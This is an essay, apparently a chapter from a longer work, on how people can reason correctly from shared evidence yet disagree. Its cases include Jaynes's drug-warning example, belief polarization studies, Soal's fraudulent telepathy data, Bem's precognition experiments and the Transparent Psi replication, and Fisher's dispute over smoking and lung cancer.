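People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence even when their reasoning isn't biased. The physicist E.T. Jaynes gave an example that *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* quotes in full. Mr N announces on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe.

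| Viewer | Prior that the drug is safe | Chance that Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Likelihood ratio in favour of "unsafe" | Posterior that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 90% | 1% | 100 | 8.3% |
| Mr B | 10% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.2% |
| Mr C | 90% | 99% | 1.01 | 89.9% |

Mr A thinks Mr N is honest, so he stops taking the drug. Mr C thinks Mr N will say anything for publicity, so he learns almost nothing and keeps taking it. Mr A, Mr B and Mr C all applied Bayes' rule correctly, but Mr A and Mr C, who began with the same opinion of the drug, are now 82 percentage points apart. Mr A and Mr B began 80 points apart and are now within about five.

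All three viewers also moved in the same direction, though Mr C moved only slightly, so the example doesn't yet explain polarization. Polarization requires someone who thinks the announcement is more likely if the drug is safe than if it isn't. Suppose a fourth viewer believes that a rival manufacturer pays Mr N to attack good products, and that he would be only half as likely to attack a bad one. If this viewer starts out 90% confident that the drug is safe, the announcement raises his confidence to about 95%.

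### When two people can rationally move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can move people apart even though they agree about how the evidence works. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, two such people must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they have different beliefs about.

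Their example has two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, which is typical of disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar and of disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar. To put numbers on it, suppose the chance of a high reading is 80% in those two combinations and 20% in the other two. Dr A starts at 60% for disease 1 and is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. Dr B starts at 40% for disease 1 and is 90% sure that it is high. After the test, Dr A's probability for disease 1 rises to 81% and Dr B's falls to 19%, even though they agree about which disease high cholesterol suggests at each blood sugar level.

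Jern and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the death-penalty experiment. They assume each participant believed that researchers tend to find what they already think, and that most researchers disagree with the participant. Suppose a supporter who is 80% confident of deterrence believes that researchers lean against it, so that 30% of studies would find deterrence if it were real and 5% would if it weren't. For her, a study that finds deterrence has a likelihood ratio of 6, because it went against the researchers' bias, and a study that finds none has a ratio of about 0.74. Together they have a ratio of about 4.4, which raises her confidence to 95%. An opponent who starts at 20% and believes researchers lean equally far the other way falls to 5%.

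At least one of them must be wrong about which way researchers lean, and they could find out by asking some researchers. But nobody recorded which way the students in 1979 thought researchers leaned, so the explanation remains only a possibility. Jern and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the theory predicts.

David Freeborn has studied larger networks of connected beliefs, in which people agree on how the beliefs are connected and how reliable the evidence is. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises the finding that shared evidence can bring two people's belief systems closer together overall while driving them further apart on the question they care about. The theorem on merging opinions doesn't rule this out, because it concerns predictions about future data.

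### When whole groups move apart

These examples explain how two people can move apart, but not why supporters as a group move one way and opponents the other. If doctors' beliefs about blood sugar were unrelated to their initial diagnoses, the test would bring as many pairs of doctors together as it drove apart. Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that the evidence people have already seen can create the necessary link between such beliefs and their initial opinions.

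In a 1991 experiment, Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a real incident in which a false alarm led the United States to prepare for nuclear war for three minutes before officials recognised the mistake. Both groups came away more convinced of their original views about whether deterrence made the country safer. The warning system failed but the safeguards worked, so people can reasonably find the incident alarming or reassuring, depending on whether they think the warning system or the safeguards matter most.

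Most of the participants already knew about the incident. According to Benoît and Dubra, those who cared most about safeguards would also have found earlier near misses reassuring, which may be why they supported deterrence. The article then gave them more of the kind of evidence that had already persuaded them. The same reasoning would apply to opponents, who would have found earlier near misses alarming.

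Benoît and Dubra suggest that the important background question could be why states adopt the death penalty. In their example, the death penalty, if it works, prevents one in ten of the increases in murder that would otherwise occur. Suppose a state adopts it and murder doesn't rise. If states adopt it because murder is about to rise, with an 80% chance of an increase if the penalty has no effect, this result has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of deterrence. If they adopt it for unrelated political reasons and that chance is only 10%, the ratio is 1.01. Two readers can therefore accept the same figures as accurate and honest and still disagree about whether they are useful evidence.

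### Telling the two explanations apart

Biased reasoning and different background beliefs can produce the same changes of opinion, so we can't tell from the changes alone which is responsible. Benoît and Dubra predict that groups will move apart when new evidence resembles the evidence on which people formed their views, but not when it is of an unfamiliar kind. If people simply favour their own side, any sufficiently mixed evidence should move them apart. They find some support for their prediction in earlier experiments. They also predict that people with stronger opinions will polarize more, but other researchers treat the same pattern as a sign of bias, so it is less useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

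Another test is to measure background beliefs before showing people any evidence. Without such measurements, a theorist can nearly always find some set of beliefs that would make the participants' responses rational. *Rational Irrationality* fits networks of beliefs to experimental data on climate change, which can help identify the beliefs that matter. A good fit would be more persuasive if the same beliefs predicted how people responded to new evidence.

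Some evidence points towards bias. Edwards (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs and judge them to be weaker. The extra time may be sensible, since a surprising claim is more likely to contain a mistake. But someone who looks for mistakes on only one side will find more of them there, and should allow for that. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that prompting people to consider opposite possibilities reduced bias in how they judged new evidence. The prompt gives people no new information about researchers or murder rates, so background beliefs alone don't easily explain why it worked.

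In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a further difficulty for the rational explanation. People can often predict how their own opinions will change. For example, someone moving to a city where nearly everyone is left-wing may expect to become more left-wing. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, if she can foresee the change, she should already have made it. This problem doesn't arise for the models of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra in the laboratory, because the participants don't know what they are about to read. The models are harder to apply to polarization that people can foresee. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that even this kind can be rational, but only by giving up some of the standard assumptions.

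Both explanations are probably partly right. But most people shift their views towards the evidence, so there is less to explain than the 1979 experiment suggested. The main puzzle is why they shift by such different amounts.

### The Kavanaugh hearing

On 27 September 2018, millions of Americans watched the same two people give conflicting testimony. Christine Blasey Ford told a Senate committee that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her when they were teenagers, and he denied it. Freeborn and colleagues report Marist polls from before and after the hearing:

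| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Believed Ford | 32% | 45% |
| Believed Kavanaugh | 26% | 33% |
| Unsure | 42% | 22% |

After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The hearing seems to have helped many people make up their minds, but on opposite sides.

Both explanations fit these figures. Viewers may have excused the weak points in their own side's testimony and focused on those in the other's. Or they may have begun with different beliefs about how often such accusations are false, or whether Ford's allies had political motives, and judged both witnesses accordingly. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations because they recorded people's conclusions but not their reasoning. The polls also don't show that anyone became more extreme. Much of the change came from undecided people choosing a side, which Kuhn and Lao distinguish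 from polarization. And some respondents may have been following party leaders or news coverage instead of judging the testimony for themselves.

### Political ideology and changing one's mind

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether some political groups are worse at responding to evidence. Some think conservatives are more rigid, others that the left and right are about equally rigid, and others that extremists on both sides are the most rigid. Researchers from all three camps tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design and carry out together. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Political Psychology*.

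The researchers listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity. The only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then had about 2,000 Americans rate possible statements and sources, and chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. In the two main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read a short report of supporting research, attributed to a source such as a university, and rated the statements again.

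Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of participants moved towards the evidence and between 11% and 25% moved away from it. Ideology made little difference. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 18. In the second, liberals moved 15 and conservatives moved 13. People with more extreme views moved slightly less, but even a large difference in extremism corresponded to only a few points on a scale from −100 to 100.

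The collaborators agreed on these numbers but not on how to interpret them. Some could see support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, because most of the small differences were in that direction, while others could see support for the view that both sides are equally rigid, because the differences were so close to zero. The collaborators had not agreed beforehand how large a difference would count, so they could not use the data to decide between the two views.

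Bowes and colleagues chose sources that both sides trusted, which removed one of the main reasons people read evidence differently. Most participants then moved in the same direction, as Jaynes's example suggests. But the researchers didn't also test distrusted sources, so we can't tell how much the trust mattered. Some participants may also have raised their ratings because they guessed the experimenters wanted them to, and some of those who moved away from the evidence may just have given a slightly different number the second time.

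### Which background belief to address first

An arguer should start with the background belief that would most change how the listener reads the evidence. Often this is a belief about the source. To check, the arguer can ask what the listener would expect the source to say if the claim were false. Mr C would answer that Mr N would say the same thing, so repeating Mr N's warning or describing it in more detail won't persuade him.

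Showing Mr C how Mr N has behaved when drugs were known to be safe would be more useful. If this persuaded Mr C that Mr N would attack only 30% of safe drugs instead of 99%, the original announcement would lower Mr C's confidence that the drug is safe from 90% to 73%. If Mr N's record is poor, or Mr C won't look at it, the arguer needs to find a source that Mr C already trusts.

When both people trust the source, they should next examine how the data came about, such as why states adopt the death penalty or what else affects a patient's cholesterol. If the two doctors repeated the cholesterol test many times and it kept coming back high, they would approach 93% and 7%. But if they tested the patient's blood sugar and found it was low, the first cholesterol result would put Dr A at 86% and Dr B at 73%.

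## The telepathy experiments: strong results that sceptics reject

Mr C ignored Mr N's warning about a drug because he thought Mr N would have given the warning whether or not the drug was safe. People can similarly dismiss a source they know nothing bad about, if the claim itself seems improbable enough. Samuel Soal, a London mathematics lecturer, reported successful telepathy experiments in the 1940s and 1950s. Many scientists rejected his results, even though they were far too good to be luck.

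### Mrs Stewart's guesses

In each trial, Gloria Stewart, one of Soal's subjects, tried to guess which of five cards another person, the agent, was concentrating on. By chance alone she would be right 20% of the time. Jaynes, who invented Mr N, analysed her results in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his textbook on probability. In 37,100 trials, the expected number of hits by chance was 7,420, with a standard deviation of about 77. Soal reported 9,410 hits, which is a rate of only 25.4% but is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

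Jaynes compared luck with the hypothesis that telepathy gave Mrs Stewart exactly the hit rate she achieved. If n is the number of trials, f her hit rate and p the rate expected from luck, the likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy is

exp(n × H), where H = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − f)/(1 − p)]

Here H is only about 0.0085, so a single trial is very weak evidence. Over 37,100 trials, however, the ratio comes to about 1 followed by 136 zeros, which would overwhelm Jaynes's prior for telepathy of one in ten billion. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, he should have been practically certain that Mrs Stewart was telepathic.

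### Adding error and fraud to the hypotheses

Jaynes was not convinced, because the report could have had other causes. Someone might have made mistakes in the records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She might have used a hidden mirror to amuse herself, or the experimenters might have invented the data. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes. He assumed that each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy. The hits are then strong evidence against luck, but no help in choosing between telepathy and deception.

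To see the effect, suppose a reader starts with Jaynes's prior for telepathy and gives deception of all kinds a probability of 1 in 1,000. If Mrs Stewart scores at the same rate throughout, the reader's beliefs should change like this:

| Trials | Luck | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 94% | 6% | 1 in 155 million |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 1 in 12 million |
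| 2,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

The last 35,000 trials make no difference to how probable telepathy is. It can never become more probable relative to deception than it was at the start, when the reader thought deception ten million times more likely. The doubter in the example of the agency's monthly verdicts faced the same kind of limit, in his case 19.

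Each new hit mainly makes the reader more confident that something went wrong. Jaynes wrote that sensational reports have "the opposite effect" from the one their authors want, and he found the same idea in Laplace, who observed two centuries ago that people who recount miracles can weaken the belief they hope to inspire. Jaynes's claim is a little too strong for this example, since telepathy does become 1,000 times more probable than it was. It would become less probable only if deception explained the report far better than telepathy did.

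### Price's accusation

In August 1955 George Price, a medical researcher at the University of Minnesota, made a similar argument in the journal *Science*. According to Time's *Science challenge to psi*, Price had believed in parapsychology until he read David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony being false would be even more miraculous. Price concluded that errors and accidental clues explained most of the successful experiments, and that the rest depended on "deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions". He described ways Soal could have cheated and proposed a test in front of a committee of twelve prominent people, most of them hostile to parapsychology.

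The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven thought this reasoning would block any revolutionary discovery. In *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956), they compared Price to someone who called Michelson and Morley liars because their experiment on the speed of light conflicted with the physics of the time. (ESP, or extrasensory perception, covers telepathy and similar powers.) They added that Price's committee was pointless, because if the test succeeded, by his own rule he would have to conclude that the committee was lying.

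Price answered in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?* (1956) that a larger committee would solve the problem. He was right if the only risk is that the members lie. If each of twelve people independently had a one in ten chance of lying, the chance that all of them lied would be one in a trillion. But a good trick could fool all twelve at once, and adding more people wouldn't help much. Automatic recording is more useful against tricks, and Price complained that Soal had dismissed the psychologist B.F. Skinner's suggestion to use it.

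J.B. Rhine, the leading American parapsychologist, rejected the test for a different reason. *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis* (Rhine, 1956) argued that nobody could produce ESP on demand, so a failure would prove "nothing at all". This can't be quite right if a success would have counted in favour of ESP, because then a failure must count at least slightly against it. Suppose a real ability shows up in one session out of 100. A single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which hardly matters, but 500 failures in a row have a ratio of about 0.007. *Extrasensory Perception* (1956), an editorial signed D.W. in the same issue of *Science*, similarly argued that scientists can't produce an earthquake on demand either, but they can wait for one, and that ESP, if it exists, should eventually appear under conditions that exclude fraud.

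In January 1972 Price published a short letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal*. Correspondence with Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine in 1955, and he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal.

### The altered score sheets

Later work on Soal's records showed that Price was wrong to suspect that. This work began with the tests of another subject, the photographer Basil Shackleton, which Soal ran from 1941 to 1943. These tests seemed unusually secure. Scott (1988), in *From the archive*, describes how witnesses attended the sessions and watched copies of the scores being posted to the Cambridge philosopher C.D. Broad. When sceptics asked for the originals in 1956, Soal admitted he had lost them and said he had left them on a train.

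In 1960 Soal also had to reveal that Gretl Albert, an agent at one session, had reported seeing him change 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. He had kept her report out of print by threatening to sue for libel. In 1973 the statistician Scott and P. Haskell found strong statistical signs of the same change in three of the 40 sessions, including Albert's. Nearly all the parapsychologists who commented still defended Soal.

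Betty Markwick changed their minds in 1978. Soal had claimed that his target numbers were random, but she found runs of up to 25 digits that he had used before. Laziness could explain the repetition, but some of the repeated runs contained an extra digit, and the extra digits nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses. The obvious explanation is that Soal left gaps or easily altered digits in his lists, then filled in or changed them once he knew the guesses.

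Markwick's 1978 evidence was about Shackleton, so it didn't directly discredit Mrs Stewart's results. In 2000 the researcher Donald West asked Markwick to help him examine the records of Mrs Stewart's guesses, which numbered a little over 33,000 according to West's Psi Encyclopedia article, *Samuel George Soal*. The article reports that most of the surviving sheets were copies Soal had made later. Some carried crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures, and on others Soal had begun to write the year as 1950 and corrected it to the 1940s. On the few original score sheets, Markwick found that some target digits that had produced hits differed from the others in ink or alignment. West concluded that nobody can trust any of the Stewart experiments, though it is impossible to know whether some of her hits were genuine.

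### Were the sceptics right for good reasons?

The sceptics were right about Soal, but this is weak evidence that their method is good. A reader with the priors in the table would have become almost certain of deception even if Soal had been honest. To judge the method, we would need to know how often it gives the right answer across many surprising claims. Jaynes describes a case in which the method failed. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed absurd to anyone who understood mechanics.

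The method also depends on the prior for deception, which sceptics rarely try to measure. Psi Encyclopedia's *Fraud in Parapsychology and Other Sciences* reports that James Kennedy listed 17 cases of fraud in parapsychology. These cases show that fraud is plausible, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many experiments were honest and how many frauds nobody has caught.

Finding deception more likely than telepathy is also different from accusing someone of fraud. Jaynes's deception hypotheses included clerical errors and a prank by Mrs Stewart, so a reader can think one of them is probably true without much reason to suspect Soal in particular. Price had no direct evidence against Soal in 1955, so he had some reason to apologise for the accusation even though it turned out to be correct. He also didn't know how Soal had cheated. Scott says the methods Price proposed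 required Soal to have two accomplices. The psychologist C.E.M. Hansel then suggested that the agents had swapped cards, but Soal showed that this could not explain all his results.

Markwick's argument was better for persuading believers, because they didn't have to share her opinion of telepathy to accept it. They could look up the repeated digits and check the extra ones against the guesses. After she published, parapsychologists generally accepted that Soal had cheated, though many thought some of his data might still be genuine. Scott complains that their belief in ESP did not visibly weaken when their strongest experiments were discredited. But losing one body of evidence should matter less to people who think they have plenty more, and Rhine had claimed in 1956 that the case for ESP would survive without Soal's work or his own.

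### How a sceptic could discover a real effect

To convince Jaynes, an experimenter would have to make deception less probable than telepathy. In principle, independent confirmation can do this, as Rhine thought, but more trials of the same kind can't. Suppose four laboratories all got results as strong as Soal's, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deception, independently of the others. The chance that all four were deceptive would be one in a trillion, a hundredth of Jaynes's prior for telepathy, so he should end up about 99% confident that telepathy was real.

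The calculation fails if the laboratories could all have made the same mistake. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the usual procedure affects every laboratory that follows it, the probability of telepathy goes back to 1 in 10 million and stays there, however many laboratories replicate the result. Selective publication has a similar effect, because laboratories that found nothing may not be counted. So the most valuable replication is one that doesn't share the original's weaknesses.

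It is even better if doubters can do the checking. In 1803 a fall of meteorites at L'Aigle in France left fragments for the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and others to examine, and educated opinion changed, including Laplace's. In the 1980s Jaynes and Larry Bretthorst developed a method for estimating frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, and it improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but this one was so large that they suspected him of being a charlatan. He and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the software, so that people could try it on data they chose.

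Parapsychologists have found it hard to offer anything comparable, partly because they say that the effect depends on who is looking for it. In *Parapsychology science of the anomalous or search for the soul* (1987), James Alcock objects that this "experimenter effect" lets them explain away failures and helps make their hypothesis unfalsifiable. A sceptic who attributes every success to unspecified deception has the same problem. Each side can avoid it by saying in advance which result would count against its view.

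### Bem's experiments

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show future events affecting people's responses. In the first, participants guessed which of two positions on a screen would contain a picture, and a computer then chose the position at random. They guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

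The argument that followed was mostly about honest error. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data* (2011) that Bem's analysis was partly exploratory, meaning that he tested some patterns on the same data that had suggested them. They also objected to his use of one-sided p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. In a simple test with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, even the effect size that best fits the data makes the result only about four times as probable as luck does, although the p-value can sound like odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an effect.

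When Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the experiments with a test based on likelihood ratios, they found little evidence for Bem's claim. Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson answered that the test had allowed for unrealistically large effects, which made a small effect look less convincing. Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* describes a reply to them, according to which the sceptical conclusions still held after a check on these assumptions. This part of the dispute was about the strength of the evidence, so the two sides could make progress on it despite their very different priors.

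Bem's results were awkward for sceptics too, because he had followed the normal practices of his field. *Feeling the future*, a later meta-analysis by Bem and colleagues that combined 90 experiments, quotes the critics Etienne LeBel and Kurt Peters, who said psychologists had to choose between revising their beliefs about time and causality and revising their beliefs about the soundness of their own methods. A sceptic with a low enough prior for precognition (knowledge of the future) can reasonably blame the methods but, to be consistent, should also have less confidence in ordinary psychological findings that rest on them.

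Bem and colleagues wanted to settle the matter by asking whether independent researchers could repeat the experiments, and their critics also wanted more replication. But combining the 90 experiments doesn't solve the problem if many of them share the disputed practices.

### One procedure, two experimenters

Richard Wiseman, a sceptical psychologist, and Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who had reported positive results, tried to remove such differences by running two studies together in the 1990s. They tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Each participant sat alone while the experimenter, in another room, watched them on closed-circuit television at some times and looked away at others. The electrical activity of the participant's skin was recorded throughout. Wiseman and Schlitz used the same equipment and procedure and drew participants from the same pool.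 In both studies, participants' skin activity changed when Schlitz stared at them but not when Wiseman did.

Ordinary psychology offers part of an explanation. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* cites a review of 464 studies of how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour, and Schlitz may have put her participants more at ease. But being at ease wouldn't have let them know when she was looking at the screen. Either they had some way of sensing it, or the difference came from luck or an undetected flaw. Schlitz's results were only just statistically significant by the usual test, so luck was a serious possibility.

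Believers and sceptics could therefore both keep their views. Believers could say the studies suggested that the experimenter matters, and sceptics could reply that a parapsychologist had once again found an effect that a sceptic couldn't. Wiseman and Schlitz ran a third study, published in 2006, to find out whether it mattered who greeted the participants or who stared at them. This time neither experimenter found an effect. The collaboration ruled out the easy explanation that the two had used different procedures, but it did not settle whether the earlier difference was real.

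### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2023, the Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment on a much larger scale. A panel that included believers and sceptics amended the procedure until they could agree on it. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* predicts that participants should guess the correct side more than half the time if ESP is real and earlier studies measured it correctly, and half the time if earlier successes came from bias and error.

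Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people. The organisers wanted readers to be able to trust the data without trusting the experimenters. The software sent results straight to a public archive as participants produced them, so experimenters could not lose the records or copy them out again years later, as Soal did. Outside auditors also checked the work.

Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time. With nearly 38,000 guesses, that result is about 10,000 times more probable if the true rate is 50% than if it is 51%, and it rules out Bem's rate of 53%. A believer could still suppose that the true rate is 50.1%, since the data hardly distinguish that from chance. But they could then no longer use Bem's 53% as evidence for such a small effect.

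In 2025, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* reported three more studies that used the project's procedures, with a combined 26,483 participants. The first found no precognition, but an exploratory analysis suggested that people were guessing slightly worse than chance, with 49.48% correct. The researchers then predicted this reversed effect in advance and found it in the second study, where 49.65% of guesses were correct (p = 0.013). The third and largest study did not find the effect, with 50.07% correct.

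The second study confirmed a prediction with 127,000 guesses, and a psychologist testing an ordinary claim might have stopped there. But its likelihood ratio in favour of any effect was at most about 20, which is negligible against a prior of one in ten billion. The third study gives some support to sceptics who would have waited for more evidence. The researchers leave open whether the second result was a statistical accident or something stranger.

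### What adversarial collaborations achieve

Researchers have used adversarial collaborations for disputes about memory, economic decisions, political prejudice, parapsychology and the risk from AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants whether it was worth the trouble. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects.

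Ten of the 29 (34%) said someone had changed their beliefs, and seven (24%) reported no change. The other 12 (41%) gave more complicated answers, such as that the studies had shown when each side's theory applies. One participant thought people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough, and Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had admitted complete defeat.

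This could mean that the participants were biased, or that both sides were partly right, as one person who had refereed several collaborations believed. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it relied on people's memories and did not measure their beliefs before and after collaborating. The sample is also likely to be too favourable, because everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. Isch and colleagues had identified one project that broke down, but nobody from it answered, and other failures may have left no public record.

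Most participants rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. Participants spent more time than usual arguing about methods, but they argued before collecting the data, when nobody yet knew which choice would help their side. Several became more sceptical of published research after seeing how easily an experimenter can design a study to support a favourite theory. Participants advised choosing opponents carefully, appointing a neutral referee and writing down everyone's predictions at the start.

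People who write down their predictions in advance can still disagree about how much each one matters. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a joint test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*, using brain recordings from 256 people who were looking at images. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the brain. The researchers did not find it. Global neuronal workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, predicted a burst of activity towards the front when an image disappeared. That was mostly missing too. Some of each theory's other predictions held, and its supporters emphasised those. Defenders of the first theory suggested that the recordings had been too limited to detect the synchrony,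 and defenders of the second denied that the missing burst was a decisive test. The two sides had agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory, but not how much those results should lower their confidence in it.

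## Smoking and lung cancer: answering a doubter without an experiment

In the 1950s, statisticians disagreed about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Believers and sceptics about telepathy could run experiments together, but nobody could run the experiment that would have settled this question. The most eminent doubter was Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist who had developed the theory of randomized experiments. He suspected that a person's genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer.

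### The London patients

Recorded deaths from lung cancer had risen steeply during the first half of the century. Some doctors blamed cigarettes, and others blamed exhaust fumes, road tar and coal smoke. Doll and Hill (1950) looked for more direct evidence by interviewing patients in 20 London hospitals. They compared 709 people who had lung cancer with 709 people of the same sex and similar age who did not. Doll (2002), in *Proof of Causality*, gives the results for men by the number of cigarettes they smoked a day:

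| | Never smoked | 1–4 | 5–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 2 | 33 | 250 | 196 | 168 |
| Men without it | 27 | 55 | 293 | 190 | 84 |
| Risk relative to men who never smoked | 1 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 27 |

The 27 is 168/84 divided by 2/27. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield later showed that this calculation gives a good approximation to the ratio of the two groups' risks if the disease is rare.

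The difference Doll and Hill found between smokers and non-smokers had less than a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance. Interviewers might still have produced it by pressing cancer patients harder about their smoking, but Doll and Hill could check this. Some patients whom doctors suspected of having lung cancer when they were interviewed turned out not to have it, and their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

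Doll and Hill also asked whether something else could lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, but they couldn't think of anything. The secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council accepted their conclusion, but by Doll's account few others did.

In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) accepted reports that 19 investigations around the world agreed with Doll and Hill, but called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". If a gene explained the first result, it would explain the others as well, just as laboratories that copy one another's procedure can all repeat the same error.

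### Fisher's alternative explanations

Fisher entered the dispute in 1957, after the *British Medical Journal* called for "all the modern devices of publicity" to warn people about smoking. He thought this would frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers about a danger that nobody had proved. He argued that when two things are correlated, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

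Fisher considered it possible that cancer caused smoking. The early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs for years, and people might smoke to soothe the irritation. Doll found this unpersuasive because most patients had started smoking in their teens, about 40 years before they became ill.

Fisher preferred to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer by a common cause, and the obvious candidate was a person's genes. Because strains of mice nearly always differ in how often they get cancer, he expected smokers and non-smokers to differ in their cancer rates too if they differed genetically. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that 12 of 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. An anonymous critic objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins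 do. Fisher then obtained data on twins in London, most of them female, and reported in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) that only 4 of 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart differed in their smoking habits, about the same as the 5 of 26 who had grown up together.

This answered the critic well and made a genetic influence on smoking quite plausible. But Fisher had no data on whether the genes that affected smoking also affected lung cancer, or by how much.

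Fisher's most awkward point for Doll and Hill concerned inhaling. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, smokers who inhale should get more of it. In their 1950 study, 62% of smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of smokers without it. Fisher obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. He calculated that inhalers had about 10% fewer cancers than they would have had at the non-inhalers' rate. He asked sarcastically why the researchers had not told the public that inhaling prevents cancer.

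Doll replied that nobody knew where in the lungs the smoke droplets settled, so nobody could predict the effect of inhaling. In a larger dataset from 1952, he and Hill found that smokers who inhaled had less cancer in the large airways but more in the outer parts of the lungs. This could make biological sense, but they had not predicted it, and the original result was still some evidence against the simplest version of their theory. Fisher kept citing that result without mentioning the later data.

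### The trial nobody could run

Fisher described the experiment that would have satisfied him. Researchers would forbid a thousand teenagers from ever smoking, and make another thousand, chosen at random, smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day. He agreed that nobody could do this to people.

Random assignment would have accounted for the gene he proposed and every other hidden cause, including those nobody had identified. Genes may influence who chooses to smoke, but a trial would assign people to smoke or not at random, so carriers of any gene would be about equally common in both groups. If cancer rates then differed by much more than chance would produce, the difference must come from smoking.

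Even without the ethical problem, the trial would have taken too long. Burney (1959) reports yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 for people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. At those rates, fewer than two in a thousand heavy smokers would die of lung cancer each year. Almost no teenagers would die of it for decades, so a trial that began in 1958 might not have given a clear answer until the 1990s.

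### Why an audience makes randomization useful

A Bayesian who only wants to inform herself never needs to randomize. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, imagine a school superintendent with one place at a private school and one at a public school. She has always believed that a child's results depend only on whether the family is rich or poor, but now she wonders whether the school is what matters. Her best test is to send a poor child to the private school and a rich child to the public one. If the poor child does much better, she has reason to doubt her old theory. A lottery might send the rich child to the private school, and then she would learn very little.

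Now suppose the superintendent must also convince a colleague who believes that public schools harm rich children but that private schools don't help poor ones. The test she chose was the best one for her own prior, but it is a bad one for his, because if the poor child does better, he can say that the public school held the rich child back.

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general model. An experimenter tests a treatment on N people and then decides whether everyone should get it. She puts weight λ on how good the decision looks under her own prior and weight 1 − λ on how good it looks to the least satisfied member of her audience. The audience members have different priors. If they shared one, she could combine it with her own and plan as if there were a single prior.

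When λ is 1, some fixed assignment is always at least as good as a random one. When λ is lower, the comparison depends on N:

- If she assigns half the people to the treatment at random and adopts it when they do better, the average success rate falls short of the best possible by at most √(1/N), whatever prior a person uses to calculate it.
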